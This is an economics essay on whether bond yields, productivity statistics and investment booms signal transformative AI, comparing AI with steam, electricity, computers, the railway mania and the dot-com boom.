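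Maresca's models predict both higher and lower interest rates. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) assumes that households' wealth when AI arrives determines how much automated labour they will control, and finds that interest rates rise substantially beforehand. In a newer model, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), AI raises growth from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to over 20%. However, Maresca describes the effect on bond yields as muted, so the newer model explains the direction of the falls in yields better than their size.

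Rich people save a larger share of their income than others do. If AI makes them richer, they may save more and push interest rates down, even if everyone's consumption is rising.

The economists Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron think good news about AI makes US government debt safer. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (The Two Cents, 2026), they start from official budget estimates that if productivity growth were 0.1 percentage points a year lower for a decade, tax revenue would fall by $572 billion but mandatory spending, such as pensions, would fall by only $43 billion. Faster growth has the opposite effect, so most of the extra revenue is available to repay lenders. They estimate that an extra 0.1 points of growth would raise the value of the debt by $1.3 trillion and, if investors fully allowed for it, lower yields by about 0.7 points.

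In one study's data, the ten-year yield fell by about 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points around each of 17 model releases, depending on the window. The falls total 1.1 to 1.5 points, which by the study's arithmetic would match a rise in expected growth of about 0.2 points a year. That is a much more believable change in expectations than the one the simple formula implies, which is a fall in expected growth.

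Faster growth could lower yields by raising tax revenue and making government debt safer, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in the price of insurance against a US government default around AI model releases. Congress could also give the extra revenue away in tax cuts, as it did with the surpluses of the late 1990s. The effect would probably run out if growth became explosive, because safer debt can lower yields only until lenders see no default risk left, while the formula linking growth to interest rates sets no limit on how far growth can raise them.

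### The rise since 2020

Interest rates have risen a lot, even though AI news seems to have lowered them over the same years. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, study the natural rate of interest, which is the short-term real rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had passed. They estimate it from inflation-linked bonds and other data, using four models that remove the extra return investors want for holding long-term bonds. The natural rate fell for decades before the pandemic and has since risen by roughly one percentage point.

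To find out why, they added up the changes within three-day windows around each kind of news, from each estimate's low point in 2020 or 2021 to September 2025.

| Days counted | Change in the natural rate, average of four estimates | Range |
|---|---|---|
| All days | +1.16 points | +0.96 to +1.47 |
| Around 52 pieces of news about government budgets | +0.23 | +0.17 to +0.34 |
| Around 26 AI release dates | −0.28 | −0.35 to −0.23 |
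| Around Federal Reserve meetings | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.06 |

Budget news explains about a fifth of the rise in the natural rate, and AI releases lowered the rate. If the windows around these events did not overlap, the natural rate must have risen by about 1.4 points on all the other days, which Christensen and Rudebusch call a puzzle. They suggest looking at global causes, since the natural rate appears to have risen in many countries.

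Timing is another reason to doubt that AI caused the rise. Most of the increase came between 2021 and 2023, and ChatGPT was not released until November 2022. But investors may learn about AI gradually, through company results or their own use of it, and a study of release dates would miss that.

The three-day windows also help separate the explanations. The ten-year yield fell by about one percentage point in total around AI releases, and the natural rate fell by less than a third of that. The rest of the fall in the yield must come from inflation forecasts, risk premiums and expected rates over the next few years. Kung and his co-authors expect safer debt to affect yields through inflation forecasts, risk premiums and the value of Treasuries as a safe asset, so it could explain much of the fall in the ten-year yield, but it doesn't explain the fall in the natural rate.

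### Yields in 2026

In May 2026, the yield on 30-year US government bonds reached its highest level since 2007, according to Reuters' *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026), and then fell slightly. Long-term yields were at multiyear highs in early September, according to MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026).

These are yields before subtracting inflation. The May peak must have been above the roughly 5.1% that the 30-year yield reached in October 2023. If investors expected inflation to average 2.5%, the real yield was a little over 2.6%. With 1% impatience and log utility, the formula gives a real rate of 2% to 3% when growth per person is 1% to 2%. Yields were high by recent standards, but the formula can account for them without expectations of explosive growth.

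Analysts offer several reasons for the rise:

- Inflation. A rise in oil prices linked to Iran unsettled bond markets in the spring, and investors changed their forecasts for Federal Reserve policy.
- AI companies' borrowing. Meta, Oracle and other technology companies had raised $250 billion in debt by early June. The Dallas Fed (2026) estimates that AI bonds could add about an eighth as much long-term debt to the market in 2026 as the government does.
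- Government debt. Investors used to accept lower yields on US government bonds because they were so safe. Lustig (2026), in *America’s Risky Debt*, argues that this premium has eroded, so yields now also reflect worries about the budget.
- Expected productivity. In a column for Reuters, Mike Dolan reports a growing view among banks and investment firms that AI will raise both investment and potential growth, and with them the natural rate.

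Only the last of these resembles the forecast that Chow and colleagues were looking for. AI companies' borrowing reflects confidence in AI, but the same confidence drives their spending on data centres, so a forecaster who has already counted that spending should not also count higher yields. MSCI also doubts that the borrowing matters much for government bonds. Since late 2025, yields on many big technology companies' bonds have moved towards those of ordinary corporate bonds, which makes the technology companies' bonds a poorer substitute for government debt.

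Dolan cites a Bank of America survey in which more than 60% of fund managers expected the 30-year yield to pass 6% within a year. With 2.5% inflation, a 6% yield would be a real yield of 3.5%. In the worked example, a 14% chance of explosive growth would produce that real yield, but so would a rate of impatience half a percentage point higher with no chance of explosive growth.

### Which direction counts as a warning

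Stanford's Transformation Tracker counts a high real interest rate as evidence of transformation, which is correct if Chow and colleagues are right. Policymakers disagree about how AI will affect interest rates. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, expects AI to raise the natural rate because companies will want to invest more and households, expecting higher pay, will save less. Kevin Warsh, who chairs the Federal Reserve, and Stephen Miran, a former governor, expect AI to increase what the economy can produce and hold down prices, allowing the Federal Reserve to keep real rates lower for some time.

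The labour share makes it even harder to settle which way interest rates would move. Dolan cites Dario Perkins of TS Lombard, a research firm, who showed that the labour share and estimates of the natural rate tend to rise and fall together. Perkins concludes that either the labour share must recover or the talk of permanently higher yields is probably wrong. A tracker that treats a rising capital share and a rising interest rate as signs of transformative AI therefore relies on a combination that, on this evidence, has been unusual.

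Suppose real yields rise noticeably over some period in 40% of cases where transformative AI is not near. Where it is near, they might rise in 60% of cases if Chow and colleagues are right, or in 25% if Maresca's newer model is right. Someone who gives the two views equal weight would expect a rise in 42.5% of cases where transformative AI is near. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.06, so a rise in yields would increase a 10% probability that transformative AI is near to 10.6%.

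A very large rise in real yields would be better evidence. If gains from AI were going to be widely shared and investors were confident of them, the 30-year real yield would be far above any recent level. In the worked example, a real yield of 8% corresponds to a nearly 80% chance of rapid growth. A US government debt crisis could also push yields that high, but it would make insurance against a US default much more expensive and would have less effect on inflation-linked bonds in less indebted countries. The rise in yields could come years before the growth, because a 30-year bond loses value as soon as its holders expect the growth.

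Low yields are much weaker evidence that rapid growth is not coming. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded in March, Halperin discussed why interest rates did not yet reflect Silicon Valley's growth expectations. Investors may disagree with Silicon Valley, or they may give explosive growth a 10% chance, which would raise yields by only a third of a percentage point. That increase could be hard to detect, because Christensen and Rudebusch's four estimates of the natural rate differ by about a point.

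## Output and productivity in past technological revolutions

Productivity growth did not give an early warning of the effects of steam power, electricity or computers. Economists know roughly when each technology became usable, when growth rose and by how much. For computers, they also have the figures that officials saw at the time, and the first official figures in the 1990s showed productivity slowing down while it was speeding up.

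### Steam and the Industrial Revolution

In 1769 James Watt patented an improved steam engine and Richard Arkwright patented a water-powered spinning machine. Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley recalculated British output in the 1980s and found that growth rose much more slowly than economic historians had believed. Earlier accounts had it taking off within a few decades, but newer data mostly support the slower rise. Crafts (2019), in *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution*, puts TFP growth between 1801 and 1830 at about 0.2% a year, compared with 1.3% in an estimate from 1981. The older work overestimated output growth, largely because it corrected for inflation with an unsuitable price index.

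In *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, Crafts and Mills (2017) fitted trend lines to yearly estimates of output per head from 1270 to 1913.

| Period | Trend growth in output per head | New technology |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1663 | 0.03% a year | None of the famous machines |
| 1663 to 1707 | 0.84% a year | None of the famous machines |
| 1707 to 1822 | 0.27% a year | Watt's engine and Arkwright's spinning machine (1769) |
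| 1822 to 1913 | 1.03% a year | Liverpool and Manchester Railway (1830) |

Britain's growth in output per head rose permanently about 50 years after Watt's patent, and only to about 1% a year. Total output grew faster because the population was also rising, but its trend growth peaked at about 2.3% a year in 1857. An alarm set at 5% annual growth would never have gone off during Britain's Industrial Revolution, which most writers use as the benchmark for transformative AI.

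The dates in the table are less certain than they look. Crafts and Mills chose their turning points by eye, starting from other historians' accounts, and they mention a study of the same data that put the breaks at 1582 and 1853. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, estimate productivity from wages and population instead of output figures. On a fixed amount of land, more workers normally means lower pay. England had almost the same wages and population around 1630 as in 1300, which suggests that productivity had hardly changed since then. Later in the 17th century, population growth no longer lowered wages, so productivity must have been rising.

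The full model in "When Did Growth Begin?" dates the start of productivity growth in England to 1600. It estimates growth of 2% a decade until 1800 and 5% a decade between 1810 and 1860, or about 0.2% and 0.5% a year. Much of the faster output growth in the Industrial Revolution came instead from land becoming less of a constraint, as steam power let people produce energy without using land.

Real wages would have been no better as a warning, because they stagnated in the 18th and early 19th centuries, a period known as Engels' Pause. Bouscasse and colleagues attribute the stagnation to rapid population growth, while others have suggested that the owners of machines took most of the gains.

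The oddest row in the table covers 1663 to 1707. Growth per head rose by 0.81 points in 1663, slightly more than the 0.76-point rise in 1822. European powers were also building the empires that Kokotajlo uses as a precedent during these decades. A statistician with modern data in 1707 could reasonably have announced a new era, but growth then fell by two thirds and stayed low for more than a century.

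### When could anyone have noticed?

Nobody published national accounts in 1822, but even good yearly figures would have taken a long time to reveal the change in trend. Crafts and Mills estimated the 1663–1707 trend from 44 years of data, with a margin of error of 0.16 points either way. The margin for a trend line is roughly inversely proportional to the length of the record to the power of 1.5, so after only 16 years it would have been about 0.76 points, the same size as the rise in 1822. A contemporary who knew the old trend would have had about an even chance of detecting the new one by 1838.

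This calculation assumes that the economy returned to its trend after each shock, as Crafts and Mills find. If shocks had permanent effects, and yearly growth had a standard deviation of three percentage points, the wait for an even chance would have been about 60 years. Using a more flexible method that lets the trend bend gradually, Crafts and Mills find no differences in trend growth between periods that are statistically significant at the usual level, even with six centuries of data.

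Steam contributed little to growth at first because little of the economy used it. Between 1760 and 1800 the stock of steam engines grew by 4.3% a year, but income from them made up only 0.1% of national income. Multiplying the two gives a contribution to growth of about 0.004 percentage points a year.

Crafts (2002) estimates in *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution* that steam added less than 0.01 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth until 1830. In 1830–60 it added 0.24 points a year, about 0.20 of which came from railways. Water power was still cheaper than steam for most of the textile industry until the 1830s. Without Watt's engine, Britain's national income in 1800 would have been only about 0.1% lower.

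Small initial size is probably less of an obstacle for AI than it was for steam. The stock of steam engines doubled about every 16 years, while the computing capacity of Nvidia's chips has been doubling about every ten months. At a 1% share of income, capital growing as fast as steam engines would add about 0.04 percentage points to annual growth, while capital growing as fast as Nvidia's chips would add nearly one point. But steam's effect was also delayed because people had to reorganise their work. IMF (2025) notes that steam power required moving workers into factories, and that computers required changing how firms ran their administration. Rapid growth in computing capacity does not by itself remove that delay.

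### Electric motors and the factory

Thomas Edison opened power stations in London and New York in 1882. Around 1900, electric motors still provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and the large gain in productivity came in the 1920s. The economic historian Paul David made this delay famous by comparing the computer with the dynamo, the machine that generates electricity.

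In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long shafts that ran under the ceilings, and belts connected the shafts to the machines. Owners built factories with several floors to keep the shafts short, and put machines where the shafts could reach them. The first factories to use electricity often replaced the engine with a large motor and left the shafts in place. This saved some fuel but had few other benefits.

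The big gains from electrifying factories came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order the work required, use lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. Few owners would tear down a working factory to do this, so the change had to wait until old plants wore out and engineers had learned to design new ones.

Crafts estimates how much electricity added to US labour productivity growth between 1899 and 1929:

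| Source | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| More electrical equipment per worker | 0.24 |
| Higher productivity in making electricity and electrical machinery | 0.06 |
| Redesigned factories | 0.24 |
| Total from electricity | 0.54 |
| All labour productivity growth | 2.15 |

The 0.24 points from redesigned factories is an average over 30 years. If the whole effect came in the 1920s, as David's account suggests, they added about 0.7 points a year in that decade, and electricity as a whole added about one point a year.

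The US government published its first official estimates of national income in 1934, so nobody in the 1920s could have looked up an official national growth rate. A count of electric motors would have given decades of notice of the productivity gains, much as a count of AI chips might now. But it would have been little help in predicting when the gains would come, because factories had been installing motors since the 19th century.

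Electricity accounts for only a quarter of the productivity growth in the table. Even with perfect statistics, a forecaster would have had trouble separating its effect from the effects of other improvements at the time.

### Computers and the revival of 1995 to 2004

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". US productivity growth had fallen from about 3% a year in the 1950s and 1960s to about 1.5% in the 1970s, and companies' spending on computers seemed to have done nothing to restore it.

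Two economists at the Federal Reserve, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, later estimated what computers, software and communication equipment had contributed. Crafts reproduces their figures:

| Percentage points a year | 1974–90 | 1991–95 | 1996–99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More IT equipment and software per worker | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.96 |
| Higher productivity in making IT | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.49 |
| Total from IT | 0.61 | 0.74 | 1.45 |
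| Everything else | 0.76 | 0.79 | 1.12 |
| Labour productivity growth | 1.37 | 1.53 | 2.57 |

IT accounts for about 0.7 percentage points of the one-point rise in productivity growth between the early and late 1990s. Crafts warns that the economic boom may have raised measured productivity growth in 1996–99.

On these estimates, computers were already providing nearly half of all productivity growth when Solow made his remark, but growth from other sources had fallen so far that people could not see computers' contribution in the total. A new technology's contribution can therefore be hidden even without a J-curve.

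The size of IT's contribution depends on what companies would have done without computers. Growth accounting assumes that they would not have invested the money. An older method, which economic historians used for railways, assumes that they would have earned the same return by investing it in something else. This method leaves out the top row of the table, which cuts IT's contribution in 1974–90 from 0.61 points to 0.17.

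Productivity growth averaged 2.9% a year from 1995 to 2004, twice the rate of the previous two decades, according to Mint. Two of the strongest years, 2002 and 2003, came after the dot-com share boom had ended. Growth slowed from about 2005 and averaged 1.5% from 2007 to 2019.

### What forecasters believed at the time

In *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth*, Edge, Laubach and Williams (2004) collected the forecasts that economists published during the productivity revival and the data those economists had at the time. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) and the White House's Council of Economic Advisers (CEA) each publish an estimate of long-run productivity growth early each year.

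| Early in | CBO's long-run estimate | CEA's long-run estimate | Growth in the previous year, as first published | The same year's growth, as published in 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.1% | 0.6% |
| 1997 | 1.2% | 1.2% | 0.7% | 2.5% |
| 1998 | 1.5% | 1.3% | 1.9% | 1.6% |
| 1999 | 1.8% | 1.3% | 2.1% | 2.6% |
| 2000 | 2.3% | 2.0% | 2.8% | 2.7% |
| 2001 | 2.7% | 2.3% | 4.4% | 2.8% |
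| 2002 | 2.2% | 2.1% | 1.7% | 2.2% |

The Council of Economic Advisers (CEA) barely changed its estimate for four years after growth had risen, then raised it by 0.7 points in 2000. Some of that increase came from a change in late 1999 to how statisticians defined and measured output, which added about 0.2 points a year to GDP growth for 1995 to 1998 and more for earlier years.

The initial productivity figures were most wrong for 1996. The St. Louis Fed's *Guiding Monetary Policy during a Productivity Boom* (2026) compares the initial and revised figures for four-quarter productivity growth. The initial figures showed growth falling from 3.4% in the third quarter of 1995 to 0.4% a year later, while the revised figures show it rising from 1.6% to 2.5%. Anyone watching for an acceleration at the time would have concluded that productivity growth was slowing.

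Better data would have helped less than one might expect. Edge and colleagues show that a simple rule reproduces the forecasts well. Each year, forecasters move their estimate of the trend about 11.5% of the way towards the latest year's growth:

new estimate = old estimate + 0.115 × (latest growth − old estimate)

If productivity growth jumped from 1.5% to 4.5% and stayed there, a forecaster following this rule would estimate the trend at about 2.2% after two years and 3% after six. When Edge and colleagues applied the rule to the revised data, the estimate rose by only 0.2 percentage points between 1995 and 2000. Ordinary yearly swings in productivity growth are about as large as the change in trend that forecasters were looking for, so they need several years of high growth before concluding that the trend has changed.

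The slowness is sensible when trends move by a point or so, but it would be a mistake in an AI take-off. After two years, a forecaster who kept following the rule would still call most of the change temporary, even though the data would already show it clearly.

Economists took just as long to recognise a slowdown. US productivity growth slowed in the early 1970s, but the Council of Economic Advisers cut its estimate of trend growth in steps, from 2.8% in 1970 to 2.4% in 1974, 2.1% in 1977 and 1.5% in 1979.

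Slow recognition of faster productivity growth also affects the bond market. In the model Edge and colleagues use, long-term real interest rates rise quickly if everyone recognises the faster growth at once, and gradually if people have to learn about it from the data. The late 1990s looked like the gradual case. Interest rates can therefore give early warning of rapid growth only if investors expect it before it appears in official statistics.

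### Greenspan's hunch and the false alarms before it

One policymaker, Federal Reserve chair Alan Greenspan, recognized the productivity revival early. In December 1995 he told colleagues that new technology was changing business in a way that happens perhaps once in 50 or 100 years, but that they might not be sure for five to ten years. In 1996 he persuaded them not to raise interest rates, although unemployment was falling and many expected inflation to follow.

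Greenspan mostly ignored the productivity figures and relied on company data. Orders for high-tech equipment had risen in 1993, when the rest of the economy was sluggish. Later, pay and profit margins both rose while prices stayed under control. If a company pays its workers 4% more per hour, raises its prices by 1.5% and keeps the same margin, its workers must be producing about 2.5% more per hour.

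The official figures also implied that productivity in many service businesses had been falling for two decades, which Greenspan thought impossible. At a meeting in early 1997, he told colleagues that the one thing they knew about the official productivity data was "that they are wrong". At the same meeting, the Federal Reserve's staff cut their estimate of trend productivity growth from 1.1% to 0.9%. They raised it to 1.5% in May 1998 and 1.9% in March 1999.

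Greenspan's hunch about productivity looks less impressive in the transcripts in *FOMC Learning and Productivity Growth (1985-2003)* (Anderson and Kliesen, 2010) than in the usual account, which ends with him proved right. He and others had raised similar hopes before.

In 1983 and 1984 the US economy was recovering from a deep recession and productivity was growing fast. *Time* magazine had just given its "Man of the Year" award to the computer. Federal Reserve staff estimated the underlying trend in productivity growth at only 1% to 1.5%, which Paul Volcker, then the Fed chairman, called pessimistic. Volcker and a colleague pointed out that nearly all of companies' equipment spending was on electronics, which seemed to promise large gains. The staff recalled in 1992 that many people had thought the trend had risen to 2% or more. Productivity growth over the decade averaged 1.4%, close to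 what the staff had expected. Computers did eventually raise productivity growth, but it took another twelve years.

A smaller false alarm followed in 1992, when productivity grew by about 3%. Some members of the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee asked why the staff expected growth of only 1.3% the next year. In March 1993 Greenspan told the committee that the pickup was probably real. According to figures published in 2004, growth was 3.6% in 1992 but 0.5% in 1993, 1.3% in 1994 and 0.6% in 1995. In 1992 companies had produced more without hiring many people, as they often do after a recession.

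Greenspan had already been hopeful for about three years when he turned out to be right in 1996. Equipment orders and companies' reports pointed to faster growth in 1983, 1993 and 1996, but growth sped up within a year or two only in the last case. Three cases are too few to give a reliable rate, but they suggest that such evidence gives false alarms more often than not.

The St. Louis Fed sees a parallel with AI because companies are increasingly optimistic about it when they talk to investors, and surveys show that workers are adopting it quickly. People had the same kind of evidence in both 1983 and 1996. Greenspan could also point to low inflation, whereas US inflation was 3.8% in October 2026.

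Kahn and Rich found that productivity data alone were not enough to identify the change in the 1990s. Their model, which also uses consumption and pay, would have detected it about two years before the CBO and the CEA recognized it.

Kahn and Rich's method was also slow to detect the end of the revival. In 2006, their *Tracking Productivity in Real Time* reported that the underlying trend was still strong despite some weak recent data, but the Cleveland Fed later dated the downturn to 2005. The CBO had made the opposite error in early 2002, when it cut its estimate by half a percentage point just before productivity grew by nearly 5% in a single year.

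### The lags compared

| Episode | Lag from invention to faster growth | Peak gain in growth | Lag in detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam in Britain | About 50 years (1769 to the 1820s) | About 0.8 points a year in output per head, from all causes | Over a century, since historians had to reconstruct the national accounts |
| Electricity in the US | About 40 years (1882 to the 1920s) | 0.5 points a year in labour productivity, perhaps 1 point in the 1920s | At least a decade, since official national income figures began in 1934 |
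| Computers in the US | About 25 years (from the first microprocessor in 1971 to about 1995) | 1 to 1.4 points a year in labour productivity | Four or five years for official forecasters, about two for the best model |

The lag between an invention and its productivity gains depends on which invention is chosen as the starting point. The lag is more than 40 years for computers, counting from the first commercial machines around 1951, and more than a century for steam, counting from the first practical steam engine, which Thomas Newcomen built in 1712. For AI, the count could start with the deep-learning breakthroughs of 2012 or with ChatGPT in 2022, and that choice moves any forecast based on these lags by ten years.

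Crafts concluded in 2002 that the wait between a technology's invention and its effect on growth had been getting shorter. The series of 50, 40 and 25 years has only three data points, each with an arguable starting date, so it is weak evidence that AI will raise growth 10 or 15 years after its invention. Economists at Citigroup expected a productivity boom "within the next few years", but they compared AI only with the internet. A comparison with electricity would have put the boom decades away.

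The sample is also biased because it contains only technologies that eventually raised growth. Economists rarely write histories of inventions that attracted the same excitement but changed little. The three episodes therefore provide some evidence about delay but almost none about how often a promising technology turns out to matter, so they cannot provide the false-alarm rate required for Bayes' rule.

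None of the three technologies brought anything like explosive growth. The largest gain in the table is 1.4 points a year, well below even the cautious definitions of transformative AI. Official forecasters took four or five years to accept a change of about that size, but that delay is a poor guide to how quickly people would recognise a change ten times larger.

All three technologies also spread at a pace limited by people, because engineers had to redesign factories, managers had to reorganise offices and workers had to learn new skills. Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, argues that this kind of friction made past general-purpose technologies change societies gradually, but that AI could be different if it ends up replacing human labour. An AI system that could redesign a factory, write its software and run it would remove much of the delay that David described.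 Construction, permits and the life of existing buildings would still slow adoption, and no past episode shows how much delay they would cause by themselves.

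## Past investment booms and the shares of their suppliers

Economists recognised the gains from past technologies years late, but investors put money into those technologies much earlier. If heavy investment and soaring share prices usually came before a lasting transformation, AI spending in 2026 would be strong evidence of another. Britain's railway boom in the 1840s and the American internet and telecom boom of 1995 to 2001 are useful test cases.

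### Britain's railways in the 1840s

By the early 1840s Britain had about 2,000 miles of railway. Between 1843 and 1846 the ten largest railways increased their mileage by 25% and their passenger revenue by 41%. Promoters proposed hundreds of new lines, and Parliament approved about 8,000 miles of them.

In the 1840s, railway share prices peaked two years before spending on railways did. Campbell (2010), in *Cross-Section of a 'Bubble'*, built a weekly share index of the railways already running in 1843. It rose from 1,000 in January 1843 to 1,718 in August 1845, then fell 58% to 727 by the end of 1850. An index of other large companies ended the period slightly above where it began. Spending on railways kept rising until 1847, when it reached £44 million, according to The Property Chronicle.

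British railway investment peaked at 7–10% of GDP during the Railway Mania, based on the GDP estimate of £460–600 million in Odlyzko (2012), *Charles Mackay's own extraordinary popular delusions and the Railway Mania*. FocusEconomics' *Railway Mania* gives 7%, which was half of all investment in the economy.

Only about 4,000 of the approved miles had opened by the early 1850s. The lines cost more than expected to build and run, and carried fewer passengers and goods than investors had hoped. As a share of the money shareholders had paid in, dividends at the established railways rose from 4.3% to 7.2% in July 1847, then fell to 2.9% by the end of 1850.

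Victorian investors roughly predicted how big Britain's railways would become, but not when. In 1845 most supporters and opponents of the boom agreed that the country would eventually need 20,000 to 30,000 miles of railway, and argued only about how quickly to build them. The network reached about 20,000 miles around 1920.

Odlyzko also describes two earlier British booms. In the 1820s investors put £43 million, about a tenth of a year's GDP, mostly into Latin American mines and loans to foreign governments, and by the 1840s the public regarded nearly all of it as lost. In the 1830s they put about £70 million into railways. Share prices collapsed early in that boom too, but investors kept paying for construction and eventually earned more than they would have on government bonds. Investors therefore could not tell from a fall in share prices which railway boom would be profitable.

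### The internet and telecoms, 1995 to 2001

American telecom companies expected internet traffic to grow exponentially, so they laid huge amounts of fibre-optic cable. Their capital expenditure rose from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000. *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast* (Slok, 2026) puts the peak of telecom and fibre investment at 1.2% of GDP. The Nasdaq index, made up mainly of technology shares, rose more than sixfold between the start of 1995 and March 2000, then lost 78% by October 2002.

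The companies that built the networks during the dot-com boom had huge capital expenditure. The valuation expert Aswath Damodaran, quoted in NDTV Profit's *The AI Boom Is Bigger Than Dotcom Bubble*, says the cycle involved none, which is fair for the companies that ran websites.

The crash in telecom shares did not mean that the technology had failed. In 2002 the industry was using only 2.7% of its fibre, but internet use grew from about 7% of the world's people in 2000 to about 29% in 2010. The recession that followed the investment boom was mild, and the faster productivity growth that had begun around 1995 lasted until 2004.

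### Cisco

Cisco made the routers and switches that direct internet traffic, so it could profit whichever network operator succeeded, much as Nvidia can profit whichever AI developer succeeds. Its revenue grew by more than 50% a year, from about $2 billion in fiscal year 1995 to $18.9 billion in 2000. In March 2000 it was briefly the world's most valuable company, at about $550 billion, or 29 times that year's revenue.

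Cisco's revenue did not predict the fall in its share price. In the quarter to January 2001, revenue was still 55% higher than a year earlier, although the shares had already lost about half their value. In the next quarter revenue dropped 30%, and Cisco wrote off about $2.2 billion of inventory it no longer expected to sell. The shares fell almost 90% from their peak and did not return to that level until December 2025.

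Network operators had bought more equipment than they needed, so Cisco's revenue in fiscal year 2002 was no higher than in 2000, even though people were using the internet far more. Sales of AI chips could stall in the same way while AI use kept growing.

Like Nvidia, Cisco financed its customers. *The Capex Cycle* (2026), a research note that compares the telecom and AI booms, covers loans to customers by the equipment makers Cisco, Lucent and Nortel. Cisco had promised about $2.4 billion in financing, roughly an eighth of a year's revenue. Nvidia's guarantees, most of which have yet to take effect, could reach more than a quarter of the revenue it expects this fiscal year.

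The parallel with Cisco is weaker on valuation. Nvidia's market value in early December 2026 was about 8 times its annualised revenue, so its shareholders have less to lose from a drop in investor optimism than Cisco's did. Their main risk is a fall in revenue.

### Can shares crash because a technology is succeeding?

Pástor and Veronesi (2009), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, offer an explanation of these crashes that doesn't assume irrational investors. In their model, nobody knows at first how productive a new technology is. A few small companies try it, and everyone learns from the results. If the results are good enough, the whole economy irreversibly adopts the technology.

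Good results raise the small companies' expected profits, which pushes their share prices up. But good results also make it more likely that everyone's income will depend on the technology, which makes the shares riskier to hold and pushes their prices down.

For example, suppose that a share will pay $150 if the technology turns out well and $50 if it turns out badly, with equal chances. While only a few small companies use the technology, investors are equally rich in both cases, so (ignoring interest) they will pay the average, $100. Now suppose the whole economy is about to adopt it, and people will be 50% richer in the good case than in the bad one. The share now pays most when people need the money least. With a risk aversion of 4, the value in the model's main version, an extra dollar in the good case is worth only 1/1.5⁴, or about a fifth, of what it is worth in the bad case. The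 price becomes

(0.2 × $150 + 1 × $50) ÷ (0.2 + 1) ≈ $67.

The price has fallen by a third, although the average payout is still $100. In the model, shares rise at first because expected profits increase, then fall as the added risk outweighs that increase. Investors don't expect the fall, but historians see it repeatedly, partly because they study the technologies that people went on to adopt.

Pástor and Veronesi found some support for this. The Nasdaq's beta, which measures how strongly its shares move with the whole market, doubled between 1997 and 2002, and its volatility tripled. The beta of US railway shares also rose sharply in the 1850s, and in 1857 those shares fell further than others.

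But Gutierrez and Ready (2026), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, reran the model and found that the crash depends on a simplifying assumption that people decide on one fixed date whether the economy will adopt the technology. Just before that date, a little good news can change the prospect from no adoption to immediate adoption, so all the extra risk arrives at once. If people can adopt at any time, good news brings adoption forward gradually, and share prices rise throughout.

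Gutierrez and Ready also found that profits fell along with share prices in the dot-com crash. If the model explained the crash, expected profits would still have been rising as share prices fell. The simpler explanation is that internet companies earned less than investors had expected.

Historians of the railway boom disagree along similar lines. Odlyzko blames delusion, while Campbell argues that investors priced railway shares consistently with other shares, given their risk, dividends and dividend growth over the following years. Without the adjustment for dividend growth, railway shares look overpriced for between 31 and 110 weeks. But investors in 1845 could only guess at future dividends, and Campbell's sample leaves out the new lines, so it provides little evidence on whether buying shares in them was sensible.

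Gutierrez and Ready found that AI companies' shares and profits rose together up to December 2025. Between the start of October and early December 2026, Nvidia lost about a third of its market value while its profits grew. Pástor and Veronesi's model predicts this pattern when good news about the technology causes the fall, but most of the news was bad for future profits. Besides the investigation at Nvidia and OpenAI's missed revenue target, the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and investors feared tighter regulation and limits on data centres, according to NDTV Profit.

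### AI spending on the same measure

In October 2026 Mint reported that capital spending on AI-related goods and services had risen by about 1.2% of GDP since the first quarter of 2020, compared with about 1.5% over the same length of time in the 1990s boom. A chart from the investment company Vanguard also shows the two booms as similar in size. Slok's figures, and those in Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), *Financing the AI Buildout*, make the AI boom two or three times as large as the 1990s one, mostly because they measure something different.

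| Source | What it measures, as a share of US GDP | AI | Telecoms and internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mint | Rise in spending since the start of the period | 1.2% | 1.5% at the same stage |
| Vanguard | Rise in spending since the start of the boom | About 1.1% by years 3 to 4 | About 1.2% at the peak, in years 5 to 6 |
| Slok | Yearly spending, with AI represented by the big cloud companies | 1.4% in 2025, about 3% a year expected for 2027–29 | 1.2% in 2000 |
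| Van Nieuwerburgh, March draft | Average over the whole build-out, mostly forecast for AI | 2.8% | 0.8% |
| Van Nieuwerburgh, September draft | The same | 3.6% | Just over 1% |

The first two rows leave out what companies were already spending when the period began. Counting from 2020 also makes the AI boom look slower, because it includes almost three years before ChatGPT. Citigroup's comparison, in an earlier Mint article, starts in 2023 and finds a bigger surge than at the same point in the internet boom. Its figure of 0.9% of GDP a year is probably the total rise since 2023, because a rise of that size every year would add up to far more than 1.2% by now.

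Slok's AI figures include what the cloud companies spend abroad and on things other than AI. Van Nieuwerburgh's depend on companies completing 183 gigawatts of new American data centres by 2032, compared with about 57 gigawatts installed today, according to CNA's *Financing of historic AI buildout raises systemic risks in US, researcher says*. The forecast rose from 2.8% in March to 3.6% in September, then fell to 3.2% in October. The historical figures also changed between drafts, with the average for interstate highways falling from 1.6% to 1.1%.

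Deciding what counts as AI spending also takes judgement. Epoch AI adds up data-centre construction, networking equipment and any spending on computers above the 2015–2022 trend. If companies are cutting other computer purchases to pay for AI, this total is too low.

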